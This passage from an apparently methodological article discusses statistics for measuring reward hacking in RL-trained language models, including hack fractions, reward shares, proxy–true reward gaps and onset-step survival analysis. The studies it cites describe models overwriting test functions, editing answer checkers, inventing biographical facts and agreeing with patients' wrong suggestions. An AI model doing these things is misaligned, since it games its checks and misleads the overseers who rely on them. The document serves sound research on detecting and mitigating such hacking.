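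A correlation of 0.035, published with a p-value of 0.010, would then have a p-value of about 0.3. About 30 of the 70 tests would fall below 0.05 even if none of the features mattered, so finding 37 would no longer be remarkable. Corrections for multiple testing don't solve this, because they rely on the individual p-values being valid. Some of the correlations are probably still real. The largest, at 0.17, would remain significant, and 26 features passed the Bonferroni correction, compared with about 12 expected by chance under these assumptions.

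### When a test on episodes is valid

A test on episodes can be valid if the claim is about the particular models that produced them. Hurlbert gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether leaves on a lake bottom decompose faster at a depth of one metre than at ten, but puts all eight bags of leaves for each depth in a single spot. A significance test on the bags is legitimate, and a significant result is evidence that the two spots differ, but not that the two depths do, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much.

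Likewise, a developer who has already trained two models and must release one needs to know which one hacks less. Other seeds don't matter for that decision. A few hundred responses from each model can be enough to show this, as long as they cover enough problems and the analysis accounts for repeated responses to the same problem.

Some biologists object to the usual remedies for pseudo-replication. *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* (2020) describes their objection that averaging each unit's samples is statistically sound but tests a hypothesis about units, when the researcher may care about the individual samples. This has some force if the question is which kinds of problem models tend to hack. It has much less if the question is whether a mitigation works, because a developer who adopts the mitigation will use it to train new models, and it has to work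 in those future runs.

The wording of a result should therefore match its unit of replication. With one run per condition and thousands of episodes, a researcher can write that the model trained with a penalty hacked less than the model trained without it. To write that the penalty reduces hacking, the researcher needs several runs per condition and a statistical test that treats each run as one observation.

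## The fraction of episodes that hack

When each run is one observation, a researcher can record the fraction of its episodes that hack instead of a yes-or-no verdict on whether the run hacked. A run in which 85% of episodes hack then scores higher than one in which 24% do, and five runs per condition give five fractions to average. This may make a mitigation's effect easier to detect than five verdicts would, depending on which episodes the researcher counts and how much runs of the same recipe vary.

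### Which episodes to count

One version of this measure is the finished model's hacking rate on a test set. Wong and colleagues use 238 coding problems that the model never saw in training. They rename the test function to one of eleven alternatives, so a model that writes run_tests() only because it did so in training no longer overwrites the test function. This rate estimates how often the finished model would exploit the loophole on new problems.

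This rate can depend on how the researcher samples the answers. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on an arithmetic puzzle in which the model can also edit the code that checks its answer. One trained model hacked 96.3% of the time when it always took the most likely next word, but 85.0% when it picked words at random in proportion to their probability. Another model hacked about 60% of the time either way. Two conditions are comparable only if the researcher samples from both in the same way.

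A second version averages the fraction over the last steps of training. It needs no extra sampling, since the last 20 steps of a coding run already contain 5,120 labelled episodes, but it describes the model's behaviour on problems it has trained on. Metoyer (2026) judges success over the final 10% of the training log in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, a study of simulated agents that can tamper with their own reward.

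The window has to cover the same steps in every condition. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tests a mitigation for models graded against written criteria, compares all runs over steps 400 to 600 because hacking grows with training time. If the mitigated runs had stopped at step 400 and the others at step 600, the mitigation would have looked more effective than it was, because hacking would have had 200 fewer steps to grow in the mitigated runs.

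The third version, the average over all of training, mixes how much a run hacks with how early it starts. If hacking jumps to level h at step t₀ of T and stays there, the average is

h × (1 − t₀/T).

A run whose hacking fraction jumps from 0 to 0.8 at step 200 of 400 averages 0.40 over training. A run that hacks at a steady 0.40 from the first step has the same average, but its finished model hacks half as often. A mitigation that only delays the jump from step 40 to step 200 would lower the average from 0.72 to 0.40, but the finished model would still hack at a rate of 0.8.

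Both patterns occur in Khalifa and colleagues' experiments. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned small models on 2,000 worked solutions, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B ended with a hack rate near 0.8 with all three mixtures, though it got there more slowly with fewer planted hacks. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 0.19 with 5% planted hacks and at roughly 0.45 to 0.52 with 10% or 20%. The average rate over training would differ between mixtures for both models, but the late rate would differ only for Qwen2.5-3B.

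The test-set rate is the most direct measure for claims about the trained model, and the late rate is a reasonable substitute. The average over training suits studies of how much hacking occurs overall. Researchers interested in delay can measure the onset step directly.

The measured fraction also depends on what counts as a hack and on the denominator. In the December 2025 coding experiments, unmitigated models hacked in about 79% of test answers, and in another 14% they solved the problem but overwrote the tests anyway. Under the broader definition that Deng and colleagues use, the fraction for the same models could be as high as 93%.

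*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a "hacked share" that rose from 56.2% to 97.8% during training. Over the same period, the share of answers that the automatic checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, and the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. These figures imply that the hacked share is a proportion of accepted answers, and that hacks rose from about 39% to 97% of all answers. The choice of denominator matters when a mitigation makes a model fail more often. If the mitigation halves both hacks and correct answers, hacks fall by half as a proportion of all answers but stay the same as a proportion of accepted answers.

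### What a yes-or-no cut throws away

The benefit of a graded measure is easiest to see when the fraction of episodes that hack is normally distributed across runs, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the mitigation shifts μ slightly. The average fraction over n runs estimates μ with variance σ²/n.

Now suppose that the researcher keeps only verdicts, with the threshold at the median, so that half the runs count as hacked. The observed share of hacked runs has variance 1/(4n). A small shift δ in μ changes the expected share by δ/(σ√(2π)), because 1/√(2π), or 0.399, is the height of the standard bell curve at its centre. Converting the share back into an estimate of μ therefore multiplies its variance by 2πσ²:

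(1/(4n)) × 2πσ² = (π/2) × σ²/n.

The variance is π/2 times as large as before, so the verdicts keep 2/π, or about 64%, of the information. About 16 verdicts carry as much information as ten hack fractions. More information is lost when the threshold is away from the median. If only one run in ten crosses it, the verdicts keep about 34%.

The loss of power can be substantial when runs are few. Suppose each condition has ten runs, the mitigation lowers the mean fraction by 1.25 standard deviations, and the threshold lies halfway between the two means. About 73% of unmitigated runs and 27% of mitigated runs then count as hacked. We calculate that a t-test on the fractions detects the difference 75% of the time, compared with 55% for Boschloo's test on the verdicts and 36% for Fisher's test.

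### Runs that hack fully or not at all

The bell curve fits poorly when hacking in an environment either takes over or never starts. In the extreme case, every hacked run reaches the same level h and every other run stays at zero, so each run's hack fraction is its verdict times h. If h is 0.7, a condition with verdicts 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 has fractions 0.7, 0.7, 0, 0.7, 0. Multiplying every observation by 0.7 shrinks the standard error and the difference between conditions by the same factor, so a t-test on the fractions gives the same p-value as one on the verdicts.

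If hacked runs differ in level, and the mitigation changes only the chance of hacking, the fraction does worse than the verdict. Let a run hack with probability p, let hacked runs vary around h with standard deviation s, and let the other runs stay at zero. The average fraction over n runs estimates ph, and its variance is

[h²p(1 − p) + ps²] / n.

If h is known, dividing the average by h gives an estimate of p with variance [p(1 − p) + ps²/h²]/n. The share of hacked verdicts estimates the same p with variance p(1 − p)/n. The relative efficiency of the fraction is the second variance divided by the first:

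1 / (1 + s²/(h²(1 − p))).

For h = 0.7, s = 0.2 and p = 0.5, this is 0.86, so ten hack fractions give as much information about p as 8.6 verdicts. The loss comes from the term ps², because whether a hacked run ends at 0.5 or 0.9 changes the average without giving any information about how often runs hack.

The table gives the relative efficiency for other values, with h fixed at 0.7.

| Spread of hacked runs, s | 10% of runs hack | 50% hack | 90% hack |
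|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.35 |

The fraction loses the most precision relative to verdicts when nearly every run hacks, which is common in unmitigated conditions. Verdicts then hardly vary, but the fraction still varies just as much among the runs that hack. If a mitigation lowers the chance of hacking from 90% to 30%, with h = 0.7 and s = 0.2 in both conditions, the fraction needs about 13 runs per condition to match the precision of verdicts from ten.

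The comparison reverses if the mitigation instead lowers the fraction of episodes that hack within each run. Suppose every run hacks in both conditions, but the mitigation lowers the average fraction from 0.8 to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.15 between runs. With five runs per condition, a t-test on the fractions detects this difference 79% of the time. A yes-or-no verdict on each run, with a threshold of 20%, would almost never detect it, because nearly every run in both conditions would count as hacked.

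A mitigation may also change both the chance that a run hacks and the level of hacking in runs that do, and the two changes can cancel out in the average. Reporting the share of hacked runs alongside their average level makes this visible. The average level among hacked runs can still mislead, because the mitigation influences which runs hack. If it prevents only the mild cases, the remaining hacked runs will have a higher average level even though the mitigation made no run worse.

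### How much runs differ in practice

Most of the December coding runs fit the all-or-nothing pattern, with the fraction of episodes that hack either close to zero or between 40% and 60%. If the hacked runs were spread evenly between 40% and 60%, h would be 0.5 and s about 0.06. With half the runs hacking, the relative efficiency would be 0.97, so the fraction and the verdict would be nearly interchangeable.

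A run's hacking rate can also level off. In Wong and colleagues' extended runs on the easier problems, each run's test-set rate at 800 steps was close to its rate at 400, so the exact stopping step mattered little.

Exploits also seem to take over abruptly when a model is trained against a fallible grader. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) rewarded a small model whenever a second language model, the judge, accepted its answer to a maths problem. Some judges accept empty answers, such as a lone "{". To make such exploits common enough to study, the researchers first fine-tuned the small model on examples of them. Every ten training steps, they sampled 200 answers and counted how many used each exploit successfully.

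Lyu and colleagues counted an exploit as having taken hold when its share was at least five percentage points above its starting value in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 of 21 runs that combined planted exploits with hard problems, and in none of the runs on easy problems. In the 24 runs of their core experiment, exploits took hold nine times. Doubling the threshold to ten points still gave nine, and halving it gave ten. Few exploits were therefore near the threshold, but these counts don't show how much exploit levels varied above it.

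In a rough comparison on real data from the same experiment, a graded outcome gave no clearer answer than a yes-or-no outcome. Lyu and colleagues wanted to predict which exploits would take hold. They compared the judge's acceptance rate for an exploit with that rate multiplied by how often the untrained policy produced the exploit. The second predictor led by 0.037 in ranking accuracy (95% interval 0.020 to 0.055) when the outcome was whether an exploit took over, and by 0.088 in correlation (95% interval 0.033 to 0.141) when the outcome was the largest rise in the exploit's share. The scales differ, but the leads are about 4.1 and 3.2 times their standard errors, respectively.

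Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found a much more gradual spread. They trained a model with about 100,000 parameters on single-digit multiplication, using a checker that accepted the same wrong answer to every problem. Their hack fraction is the probability that a rewarded answer is wrong, averaged over problems. It started at about 0.13. Five of the ten runs in this condition ended between 0.02 and 0.08, four between 0.14 and 0.22, and one at 0.56.

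A yes-or-no verdict on each run would discard much of this information, and the result would depend on the threshold, since five runs end above 10%, two above 20% and one above 50%. But the average depends heavily on the run at 0.56. Without that run, the mean falls from 0.16 to 0.11 and the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.07. One extreme run in ten can therefore more than double the noise that a mitigation's effect has to exceed.

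All of this spread comes from differences between runs, not from sampling episodes. The model has only 100 possible answers to each problem, so Li and colleagues could calculate every probability exactly.

With the learning rate tripled, the hack fraction rose in all ten runs, by 0.60 on average (standard error 0.084). That implies an average final level of about 0.73 and a standard deviation of about 0.27 between runs. So final levels can differ widely even when hacking grows in every run.

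A fraction can also miss differences near zero. Li and colleagues compared the ordinary model with separate copies that each trained on a single problem. When the checker accepted a given wrong answer on only one problem, both versions ended with so little hacking that the hack fraction couldn't distinguish them. Their log-odds, here the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of an accepted wrong answer and that of the correct one, differed by 1.00 (95% interval 0.36 to 1.56). In larger settings, researchers have to estimate these probabilities from samples. If a run produces no hacks in 256 episodes, its estimated log-odds are minus infinity, and any correction the researcher adds to avoid this will strongly affect the average.

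### When hacking doesn't start from zero

A graded measure is most useful when the model already hacks before training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, hacks outnumbered correct answers, about 39% to 30.5%, before reinforcement learning began. A rule that compares the two would have classified the model as hacking at step zero, so it could not have detected the increase in the hacked share that training produced in all five runs.

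Wong and colleagues compared hacking rates in their medical chat environment because the untrained model also hacked some of the time there. Patients posted the questions online, and each question ends with a leading suggestion about the diagnosis, which is right half the time. For example, a patient might ask whether smoking helps strengthen the gums. A larger language model compares the answer with a physician's reply. Agreement with the physician earns 1.0, while an incorrect answer that agrees with the patient's suggestion earns 0.5. A response counts as a hack if it goes along with a wrong suggestion.

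The researchers trained ten runs of 400 steps per condition and tested each finished model on 662 held-out questions. Two mitigations lowered the rate to that of models trained without the incentive to agree. A classifier that reads the model's internal activations lowered it by 22.4 percentage points compared with unmitigated training, and a language model judge lowered it by 23.2 points. Accuracy on questions without leading suggestions fell by 1.2 points with the classifier and did not fall with the judge.

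These differences are large for an experiment of this size. By the approximation above, ten runs per condition can detect an effect of 22.4 points with 80% power if the standard deviation between runs is below about 18 points. With five runs per condition, the standard deviation must be below about 12 points. The test set adds little noise, since 662 questions give a standard error of at most two points per run.

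The mitigated runs also trained on easier questions, so the reductions in hacking can't be attributed to the classifier or judge alone. A response can count as a hack only when the patient's suggestion is wrong. If half the test questions have wrong suggestions, as in training, the hack fraction can't exceed about 50%, and an overall fall of 22.4 points is a fall of about 45 points on the questions where hacking is possible.

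In the paper's third environment, you can't always tell from an average which pattern produced it. The model writes short biographies and earns extra reward for detail, which it learns to get by inventing facts. A biography counts as a hack if its detail score is above 0.70 and its correctness score is below 0.20. The best judge-based mitigation lowered the hacking rate by 86.2 percentage points, and the best classifier-based one lowered it by 9.

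A fall of 9 points could mean that all ten runs hacked slightly less or that one run in ten stopped hacking. Judging by the detail scores, the change seems to have been spread over several runs. The scores averaged 0.96 without a mitigation and 0.88 with the classifier. Models trained without the extra reward for detail scored 0.37. If one run had dropped to 0.37 while the other nine stayed at 0.96, the standard error of the average would have been about 0.06, twice the published 0.03.

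## The share of reward earned by exploits

The hack fraction gives every hack the same weight, whatever it earned, while the exploit reward share weights hacks by their reward. If hacks, correct answers and other responses make up fractions h, c and o of the episodes in a window of training, and earn r_H, r_C and r_O on average, the share of all reward that comes from hacks is

h × r_H / (h × r_H + c × r_C + o × r_O).

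The share of reward earned by exploits can differ between environments even when the fraction of responses that are hacks is the same. A hypothetical model gives responses that are 40% hacks, 40% correct and 20% neither. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, a hack and a correct answer each earn 3.5 and other code that compiles earns 0.5, so the share is 1.4/2.9, or 0.48. In their medical chat environment, a hack earns half as much as a correct answer, and the share is 0.2/0.6, or 0.33.

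*Verifier Errors in RLVR* uses a simpler version, the hacked share. Its checker pays 1 for every answer it accepts and 0 for the rest, so the share of reward that comes from hacks is the proportion of accepted answers that are wrong:

q = p_H / (p_G + p_H),

where p_H is the rate of accepted wrong answers and p_G the rate of accepted correct ones.

In that study, the language model Qwen2-0.5B had to replace six digits according to a table of rules and write out the resulting 12 digits. The checker read only the last two. Each prompt included a hint with only those two digits correct, so copying the hint was a hack. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers, then ran GRPO from that starting point with five seeds. They tested each finished model on 32 new prompts, with four responses per prompt.

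The average hacked share rose by about 42 percentage points with this mixture. With a second mixture, which contained fewer rejected answers, it rose from 61.2% to 99.5%, again over five seeds. In the first experiment, the hack fraction rose by 58 points. We calculate that about 23 of those points came from the checker accepting more answers overall, and about 35 came from accepted answers shifting from correct to wrong, which is the only part of the rise that changes q.

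### How closely the share tracks what training reinforces

The main argument for the share is that training responds to reward, so a hack that earns more should have more influence on the model. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* makes this precise for an idealised form of training that follows the exact gradient of the average reward. That gradient is

p × [(1 − q) × s_G + q × s_H],

where p is the acceptance rate, and s_G and s_H are the directions in which the model's weights would move to make correct answers or hacks more likely. The hacked share is thus the weight that training puts on the hack direction. As q grows, so does the pressure toward more hacking, if nothing else changes.

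A simulation in the same paper illustrates the feedback. The researchers started a simple policy with two thirds of its answers accepted and varied only the initial hacked share, q. When q started at 0.1, correctness improved throughout training. When it started at 0.3, correctness improved and then declined, and at 0.5 correctness declined from the start.

GRPO weakens the connection, because it compares each response with others to the same problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, work out the normalised score of a hack when k of the K responses in its group pass and the others all earn the same lower reward:

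√[(K − 1)(K − k) / (K × k)].

In a group of 16 responses, GRPO gives a hack an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only response to pass, 0.97 if eight pass, and zero if all 16 pass. In the coding environment, however, the exploit reward share is 0.32 for a group with one hack and 15 failures, and 1 for a group with 16 hacks. The share is therefore highest when GRPO has stopped reinforcing the hack on that problem.

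Li, Wang and colleagues instead add up the normalised scores of the hacks and divide by the group size. They calculated this sum from each run's starting model, with that run's mitigation applied. Its sign correctly predicted whether hacking would die out or persist in 33 of 39 runs. Its size was less useful, since one mitigation had a more negative sum than another but left more hacking. For claims about what GRPO reinforces, this sum is still a better choice than the exploit reward share, which describes what the run earned.

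### When the denominator moves

The hacked share of rewarded responses depends on how often the model answers correctly as well as how often it hacks. If 20% of a model's responses are hacks and 60% are correct, the hacked share is 25%. If correct answers then fall to 30% while hacking stays the same, the share rises to 40%. A mitigation that made the model worse at programming would therefore appear to have increased hacking.

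The table gives further invented cases. The last column uses the coding environment's rewards and assumes that all code compiles.

| Hacks | Correct answers | Hacked share | Exploit reward share in the coding task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 25% | 24% |
| 20% | 30% | 40% | 35% |
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 41% |
| 30% | 60% | 33% | 33% |
| 2% | 0% | 100% | 13% |
| 0% | 0% | undefined | 0% |

Hacking becomes more common from the third row to the fourth, but both shares fall because correct answers triple. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* notes that q can fall while p_H grows, so its mitigation targets p_H.

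When Khalifa and colleagues tested their models on ordinary programming benchmarks, they divided the number of confirmed cheats by the number of solutions that passed the visible tests. They argue that if all solutions were counted, a model that failed every test would have a hacking rate of zero without having shown any resistance to hacking. This is a good reason to use the share when describing how a given model gets its reward. It is less convincing when comparing mitigations, since a mitigation can also change how many solutions pass.

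In an extreme case from their mitigation experiments, a strict instruction not to tamper with the tests brought hacking below 20% of responses, but correct solutions fell to zero. Any remaining hacks therefore made up 100% of the passing solutions. If none remained, the share was undefined.

Leaving out runs with an undefined share would remove the runs that a mitigation damaged most, and scoring them as zero would make the damage look like success. It is better to report the number of undefined runs and compare conditions on a measure that every run has, such as the hack fraction. In the coding task, the small reward for compiling avoids division by zero, but a model that has stopped solving anything still gets a share of 0%, the best possible score.

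The share is also unreliable when a run earns little reward. If the checker accepts four of 256 answers and three are hacks, the share is 75%, but relabeling one of the four would change it by 25 points. With 200 accepted answers, relabeling one would change it by half a point.

A very large change in the share can still be informative by itself. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model with a penalty for suspected cheating and found that cheating fell from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. A share of 5% means 19 honest solutions for every cheat, so cheating could have stayed equally common only if successful cheats made up no more than 5% of all responses to begin with. A fall from 40% to 25% would be much harder to interpret.

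### Penalties change the reward itself

Many mitigations work by reducing the reward for hacks, which lowers the exploit reward share even if the model's behavior doesn't change. Khalifa and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 1 − p for a detected hack, with penalties p of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. For a model with 40% hacks and 40% correct solutions, the share is 0.50 without a penalty and 0.1/0.5, or 0.20, with the largest penalty.

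Larger penalties produce numbers that make no sense as shares. Li, Wang and colleagues gave each detected hack in the coding task a reward of −2.5. If 20% of responses are detected hacks, 40% are correct and 40% merely compile, hacks contribute −0.5 to an average reward of 1.1 per episode, so their "share" is −0.45, compared with 0.30 under the original rewards.

Both conditions should therefore use the original, unpenalised reward, which means saving it for every episode before applying the penalty. If a mitigation discards suspicious responses before an update, the calculation should still include their original reward, because those responses are part of how the model behaved.

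### Averaging runs and pooling their reward

There are two ways to get a single share for a condition. One is to calculate each run's share and average them. The other is to add up the hack reward from all runs and divide it by their total reward. Pooling gives each run a weight proportional to the reward it earned:

pooled share = Σ R_i S_i / Σ R_i,

where R_i is the total reward of run i and S_i is its share.

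In a hypothetical condition with five equally long runs, two learn to hack. The checker accepts 95% of their answers, and 90% of those accepted answers are hacks. The other three runs never hack, and the checker accepts 40% of their answers. The share of accepted answers that are hacks averages 0.36 across the five runs, but pooling the accepted answers from all runs gives a share of 1.71/3.10, or 0.55.

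Pooling tends to exaggerate hacking because runs that hack usually earn more. It also gives longer runs more weight. Each run should count equally if the question is how a typical run of the recipe turns out. Averaging the runs' shares also gives the researcher five values to compare with those of another condition, while pooling gives only one and hides the variation between runs. However, pooling gives less weight to a run whose share is based on only a few accepted answers.

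Pooling over problems within a run causes a similar distortion. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of answers to an easy problem and 10% of answers to a hard one, and hacks make up 5% of the accepted answers on the easy problem and half of those on the hard one. The pooled hacked share is 0.09/0.90, or 10%. If training raises acceptance to 100% on both problems while the hacked share on each stays the same, the pooled share rises to 27.5%.

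For their multiplication experiments, Li and colleagues derive that the pooled share would rise by 0.057 even under idealised training that left each problem's share unchanged. They avoid this drift by averaging the shares of individual problems. With only 16 sampled responses per problem instead of exact probabilities, many hard problems would have no accepted answers and therefore no share to average.

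*Verifier Errors in RLVR* pools its counts over prompts, but this drift can't explain its main result. Correct answers almost disappeared, whereas they would have become more common if acceptance had risen on every prompt and the mix of correct answers and exploits among accepted answers had stayed the same.

### The gap between proxy and true reward

Subtracting the true reward from the proxy reward the model earned avoids the problem of a shifting denominator. In Khalifa and colleagues' Countdown-Code environment, the proxy reward is 1 if the solution passes the editable test, and the true reward is 1 if the arithmetic is correct for the original numbers. The true reward is used only for evaluation, never for training.

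A hack has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. If the test accepts every correct solution, the average proxy reward minus the average true reward equals the fraction of solutions that are hacks. For example, if correct answers fall from 60% to 30% while hacking stays at 20%, the average proxy reward falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the gap remains 0.2. The share of reward earned by hacks is this gap divided by the average proxy reward.

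In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, a hack that compiles earns 3.5 but would earn only 0.5 under the original tests, so the gap between average reward earned and average reward under the original tests is three times the hack fraction. Multiplying every run's score by three doesn't change the result of a t-test, so the gap gives no more statistical power than the hack fraction. But a reader can calculate the gap from two published reward curves, without labels for individual episodes.

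Because the gap is measured without labels, it also counts honest mistakes that the proxy misses. One of Khalifa and colleagues' models wrote a program that added up time intervals but failed when they overlapped. It passed the visible tests, which had no overlapping intervals. The researchers treated this as an ordinary bug, but it would add to the gap just as a hack would.

A small gap also doesn't show that a mitigation succeeded. The strict instruction that eliminated correct solutions would leave a small gap once hacking stopped. Removing hacked examples from the fine-tuning data would also leave a small gap, but it kept hacking near zero while the true reward reached about 0.78. The average true reward distinguishes the two.

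### When the share adds to the hack fraction

If both conditions earn about the same reward per episode and every hack earns the same reward, the share is the hack fraction multiplied by a constant, so it adds no information to the hack fraction. It also adds little when nearly every answer is accepted, as at the end of the *Verifier Errors in RLVR* runs, where the two measures differed by less than a percentage point. The share is more informative when some hacks earn more reward than others, or when the question is how much of a rise in reward is real progress.

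The share of reward earned by exploits can give more statistical power than the hack fraction when hacking takes over some runs and leaves others clean. In an invented example, three coding runs all learned to hack, with hack fractions of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and correct answers at 6%, 5% and 4%. Their exploit reward shares are 0.80, 0.89 and 0.95. The shares are closer together than the hack fractions because failed responses lower the hack fraction but earn little reward.

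If 90% of runs hack and hacked runs vary this much, the exploit reward shares of ten runs give as much information about the chance of hacking as about 9.3 verdicts on whether a run hacked, compared with 5.5 for ten hack fractions. This is still no better than counting the hacked runs, which uses all ten verdicts. The share also makes reductions in hacking within hacked runs look small. With 5% of answers correct, lowering the hack fraction from 0.9 to 0.5 lowers the share only from 0.94 to 0.81.

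The share has less power than the hack fraction when runs hack at similar rates but differ in how many problems they solve. If every run hacks in 20% of episodes and correct answers range from 30% to 60%, the hack fraction doesn't vary, while the hacked share ranges from 25% to 40%. That variation is noise in a test of whether the mitigation reduces hacking, and more episodes per run would not remove it.

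## The step at which hacking begins

Two recipes can end with the same amount of hacking but reach it at very different steps. If five runs with a mitigation and five without all finish with a hack fraction of 0.9, neither the verdicts nor the late hack fractions show a difference, even if the mitigation delayed hacking by 100 steps. The onset step would show the delay, but it is harder to analyse than the other measures because a run that never hacks has no onset step.

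### Choosing the threshold

If H_t is the fraction of episodes at step t that are hacks, the onset step for a threshold τ is

t_τ = min{t : H_t ≥ τ}.

Deng and colleagues set the threshold τ at 0.5, so hacking begins when half of the episodes are hacks. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on problems whose tests had three loopholes. They used a threshold of 0.25 and required the hack fraction to stay above it for two consecutive evaluations. Under Wong and colleagues' rule, hacking begins when hacks outnumber correct answers, so the threshold is not fixed.

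The choice of threshold has little effect on the measured onset if hacking takes over suddenly. In Prime Intellect's experiments, the word "silver" went from appearing in almost no responses to appearing in half of them in about 20 steps, so thresholds of 0.25 and 0.5 would give onsets roughly ten steps apart. When hacking grows slowly, the choice of threshold can change the measured onset more than the mitigation does.

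Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured this sensitivity in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-4B on open-ended tasks that a language model graded, and added a bonus for one arbitrary feature, such as self-praise or a particular layout. They counted hacking as having begun once the smoothed average bonus and the smoothed share of top-scoring answers with the feature had both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds, with the threshold for the share ranging from 15% to 30%.

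Hacking emerged in six of Wang and colleagues' eight settings. In one run, which rewarded certain words in answers to health questions, the onset fell between steps 91 and 95 for all 12 pairs of thresholds. In another, which rewarded a layout, it ranged from step 301 to step 443. Wang and colleagues use the most frequent of the 12 values and publish the range beside it. Each setting had only one run, so the range reflects the choice of thresholds and doesn't measure how much the onset would change with another seed.

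A mitigation may also slow the growth of hacking without delaying its first appearance. Wong and colleagues saw signs of this when they rewarded the model for each test its code passed instead of only for passing all of them. The first hacks appeared at about the same time, but hacking took longer to become dominant, though this delay was not statistically significant. A real delay of this kind would be visible at a threshold of 50% but not at 1%, so a study of delay should report at least one low threshold and one high one.

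### Reading the onset from a noisy curve

The first crossing of a threshold is sensitive to noise because one unusual batch can trigger it. Suppose a run's true hack fraction stays at 0.45 for ten steps, and each step has 256 responses to 16 problems. If labels for responses to the same problem have a correlation of 0.3, the measured fraction has a standard error of about 0.07 and reaches a threshold of 0.5 about a quarter of the time. By our calculation, the run has a 94% chance of crossing that threshold at least once in the ten steps.

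Requiring two crossings in a row reduces that chance to about 39%, but the rule must also specify how to treat a run that first crosses at its last evaluation, since no later evaluation can confirm it. Smoothing also helps. Wang and colleagues average each signal over five steps, centred on the current one, which cuts independent noise by more than half and moves a sudden onset by at most two steps.

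Sparse evaluations make the onset less precise. If a researcher tests the model every 50 steps and first finds hacking at step 200, the hacking began somewhere between steps 151 and 200. This rounding error has a standard deviation of about 14 steps, which is harmless if onsets differ by 60 steps between runs. With evaluations every 200 steps, the standard deviation would be about 58 steps, and many runs would share the same recorded onset. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (2026), a study of networks that suddenly learn arithmetic after long training, has this limitation because it tested most networks only every 200 epochs. Training logs usually include labels for the episodes at every step, so they give a more precise onset than test-set evaluations do.

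Researchers should find each run's onset before averaging, because the onset of the average curve can be far from that of a typical run. In an invented example, four of five runs jump from 0 to 0.8, at steps 60, 80, 200 and 300, and the fifth never hacks. The average curve passes 0.25 at step 80, when the second run jumps, but the median onset is step 200. The average curve also looks gradual, although each run that hacked changed abruptly. Beigi and colleagues read their onset of about step 164 from curves averaged over runs, so it doesn't show how much the runs differed.

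Steps are also a poor unit for comparing recipes with different batch sizes. Deng and colleagues found that sampling more responses per problem can make hacking begin earlier. With 64 responses to each of 16 problems, a step has 1,024 episodes instead of 256. If the larger batch moved the onset from step 100 to step 50, hacking would still begin after more episodes, 51,200 instead of 25,600.

### Runs that never reach the threshold

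A run that ends before reaching the threshold is censored, meaning its onset is known only to be later than its last step. In Prime Intellect's "Tuesday" run, for example, the word appeared in just under half of the stories when training stopped, so the published table gives the time to 50% as more than 100 steps.

Dropping censored runs, those that end before hacking begins, can reverse a result. In a hypothetical experiment with 400-step runs, five runs without a mitigation begin hacking at steps 80, 100, 120, 140 and 160. Of five runs with the mitigation, two begin at steps 90 and 110, and three never do. Among the runs that hacked, the average onset is step 120 without the mitigation and step 100 with it, so the mitigation appears to speed up hacking even though it kept three of five runs from hacking.

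The average step at which hacking begins is meaningful only when reported with the number of hacked runs it covers. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares game-playing agents with and without memory, reports the median step at which agents learned the task, along with the number of seeds that learned it.

Deng and colleagues instead assign the last step to runs that never reach the threshold. In the invented experiment, this raises the mitigated average to 280, which is 160 steps later than the unmitigated one. But the size of the gap depends on when training stopped. If the same three runs stayed clean until step 800, the average would be 520 and the gap 400 steps. The mitigated median would equal the length of training, because more than half of the mitigated runs are censored. The comparison becomes unfair if the conditions train for different numbers of steps, since a clean run that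 stopped at step 200 would count as hacking earlier than one that stopped at step 400.

One of Deng and colleagues' eight test recipes, which had a lower learning rate than the others, shows how this convention can make a summary misleading. They repeatedly split its ten runs into two groups of five and compared the groups' median onsets. The difference averaged exactly zero over 100 splits, and so did the error in the 20th percentile. Probably no run reached the threshold, so all ten received the same last step. If so, the zeros mean that hacking is rare under this recipe within the training period, and they give no information about how precisely five runs can locate an onset.

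### Survival curves, hazard ratios and restricted means

Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and their methods carry over to training runs. A survival curve S(t) shows the proportion of runs that have not begun hacking by step t. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates it by multiplying one factor for each step at which some run begins:

S(t) = product of (1 − d_j / n_j) over all onset steps j up to t,

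where d_j is the number of runs that begin hacking at step j and n_j is the number still running and clean just before it.

Suppose, of five runs, one begins hacking at step 90, one crashes at step 150 while still clean, one begins hacking at step 200, and two stay clean until step 400. After step 90, S is 4/5, or 0.80. The crash doesn't change S, but it leaves only three runs under observation, so the onset at step 200 lowers S to 0.80 × 2/3, or 0.53. Excluding the crashed run entirely would give 0.50, and counting it as clean until step 400 would give 0.60. The Kaplan–Meier estimate uses the crashed run's 150 clean steps and assumes only that its later risk of hacking would have been the same as the other runs'.

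A hardware failure probably has nothing to do with hacking, so a run that ends this way can be censored. But if a researcher stops a run because its answers look suspicious, that run was at higher risk of hacking than the rest, and censoring it makes the recipe look safer than it is. Researchers shouldn't censor degenerated runs either, because their risk of later hacking differs from that of the other runs.

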